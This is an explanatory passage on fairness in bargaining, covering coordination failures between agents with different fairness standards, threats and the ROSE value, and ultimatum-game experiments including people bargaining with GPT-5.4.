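In the simplest game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. Maximizing the total and favoring the worse-off player are both impartial standards, but two agents that follow different ones will keep choosing differently and earn nothing.

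The second game takes place on a grid. The players can take "cooperation" coins only by moving onto them together. Taking these coins maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more than the other. A single player can take "disagreement" coins alone, so an agent that cares about equality lets the disadvantaged player take some of them.

Stastny and colleagues used a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent follows the best joint plan under its own standard and punishes departures from that plan. In the table, 1 means the best possible outcome under at least one of the standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

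| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards of fairness scored 0.12 in one combination, partly because each mistook what the other considered fair for cheating and punished it. The reverse combination scored 0.92. A likely reason is that each agent then held the standard that favoured the other, so neither took anything the other objected to. Disagreement about fairness seems to do the most harm when each side holds the standard that favours it.

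The agents in the "either" row and column could switch standards. If one found that its partner was following another acceptable standard, it chose again at random between the two and did not punish. Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

That flexibility is easy to exploit. When a flexible agent meets one that accepts only equality, it always follows equality. A firm could therefore gain by training its agent to recognise only the standard that suits the firm. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents that adapt to more standards cooperate more reliably but are more vulnerable to exploitation.

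They also work out that when two agents have clashing standards and neither will make itself exploitable, each can expect at most the lower of the two amounts that the standards would give it. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, that is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. The players could reach this by both choosing Bach a third of the time, both choosing Stravinsky a third of the time, and getting nothing the remaining third of the time.

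A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had proposed the same outcome, with each side getting what the other thinks it deserves. If a buyer thinks an even split is fair and a seller thinks it deserves 55, the buyer gets 45 and the seller 50. This wastes 5 of the surplus, half as much as when the buyer follows the refusal rule alone. But the two sides would have to agree on how to waste it, and neither would lose anything by claiming a larger fair share, so pirates would be a problem again.

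*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes another approach, which the Center on Long-Term Risk is studying to prevent conflict between AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every side does better, whatever strategies they started with. It can make disagreements less harmful without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. However, agents might still lock in commitments that rule it out.

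### Threats

An unfair offer still gives the responder something, whereas a threat can leave the responder worse off than if it had never met the other side. Suppose a supplier threatens to sabotage a buyer's production line unless the buyer pays 10. The supplier contributes nothing, so its fair share and the limit *F* / *K* are both 0. If sabotage costs the supplier nothing, the buyer should never pay.

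If carrying out the threat would cost the supplier 5, the buyer can pay just under a third of the time. The supplier then expects slightly less than 10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0, so the threat isn't worth making. But refusal is much riskier here than in a sale, and a participant in the 2026 debate remarks that nobody recommends refusing to hand a wallet to an armed mugger. If the sabotage would cost the buyer 100, one refusal that fails to deter the supplier costs more than many lost deals.

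Threats can also distort the calculation of a fair share. Suppose a supplier can make a part in two ways. Its preferred method earns the supplier 40 and the buyer 20. The other method earns the supplier 30 and the buyer 80, so the buyer has good reason to pay the supplier to switch. The supplier could also sabotage the buyer, which would leave the supplier with 35 and the buyer with −100.

One way to define a fair deal is to start from the outcome that most favours the supplier relative to the buyer and split the gains from cooperating evenly. Here that outcome is sabotage, which leaves the two sides with a combined −65. Cooperating raises the total to 110, so each side gains 87.5, and the supplier ends up with 122.5 and the buyer with −12.5. Without the option of sabotage, the same method would give the supplier 65 and the buyer 45, so this definition of fairness rewards the supplier for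 finding a way to do harm.

The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), a bargaining solution, avoids this. It assumes that a player left alone would pursue its own profit. The supplier would then choose its preferred method and earn 40, so the buyer pays it 10 to switch. The supplier gets 40 and the buyer gets 70, whether or not sabotage is possible.

The buyer gets the whole gain here because it can offer only money. In general, the ROSE value averages over who moves first. In the camera sale, whichever side moved first would take the whole surplus, so the average is an even split at a price of 150.

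Under the ROSE value, a player can still gain from a threat that punishes only the choices it dislikes, for example by making every method except one much worse for the other side. But its reward depends on how much it gains from the choice it prefers, which a more severe punishment doesn't increase.

### How often people refuse

In ultimatum games, people usually accept an even split, and the lower the offer, the more often they refuse it. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, so a proposer who kept 70% would have expected less than 40% of the total. The farmers refused more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires.

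*Ultimatum Game* finds a similar pattern in other experiments, where each dollar a proposer held back lowered its expected earnings by about 80 cents. Refusing this harshly can make sense if proposers are hoping to meet a responder who accepts low offers. People also consider what the proposer could have done. They are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if they know that the rules prevented a higher offer, in which case refusing couldn't have led to a better one.

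People who bargain with an AI system may care less about fairness, since a machine has no use for the money. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Pairs divided 100 points through up to three offers, and whoever refused an offer could make the next one. Some participants bargained with each other and others with GPT-5.4. In a third group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid based on what an AI agent had earned by bargaining with somebody else.

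| Who made the offer | Unfair opening offers accepted |
|---|---|
| Another person | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings might go to a person | 97.6% |

Fu and colleagues counted any offer below 50 as unfair. GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40, and responders could not do better by refusing. Their points lost 60% of their value after one refusal, so even if the model had then offered all 100 points, they would have been worth only 40. People still refused 14% of its unfair offers when nobody else stood to gain, but only 2.4% when another person might gain.

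Fu and colleagues favour concern for that person as the explanation, though they never explicitly told participants that the AI agent's points could go to somebody else. Participants knew only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and had to infer the rest.

The result matters for commercial agents, which always bargain on somebody's behalf. At an acceptance rate of 97.6%, an agent that keeps 60 earns 58.6 on average from its opening offer alone, more than it would from an even split. However, people may feel less sympathy for a large company than for a fellow participant, and other experiments have had different results. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game in which people rejected unfavourable offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans.

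People also offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, an average of 38.2 points compared with 41.7. The model accepted about 82% of their unfair offers. When it refused, it usually made a generous counteroffer, giving the person an average of about 58 points, worth about 35 after the delay. At these rates, someone who tried to keep 62 points and accepted any counteroffer would expect to get about 57. GPT-5.4 refused too rarely and countered too generously to make unfair offers unprofitable.
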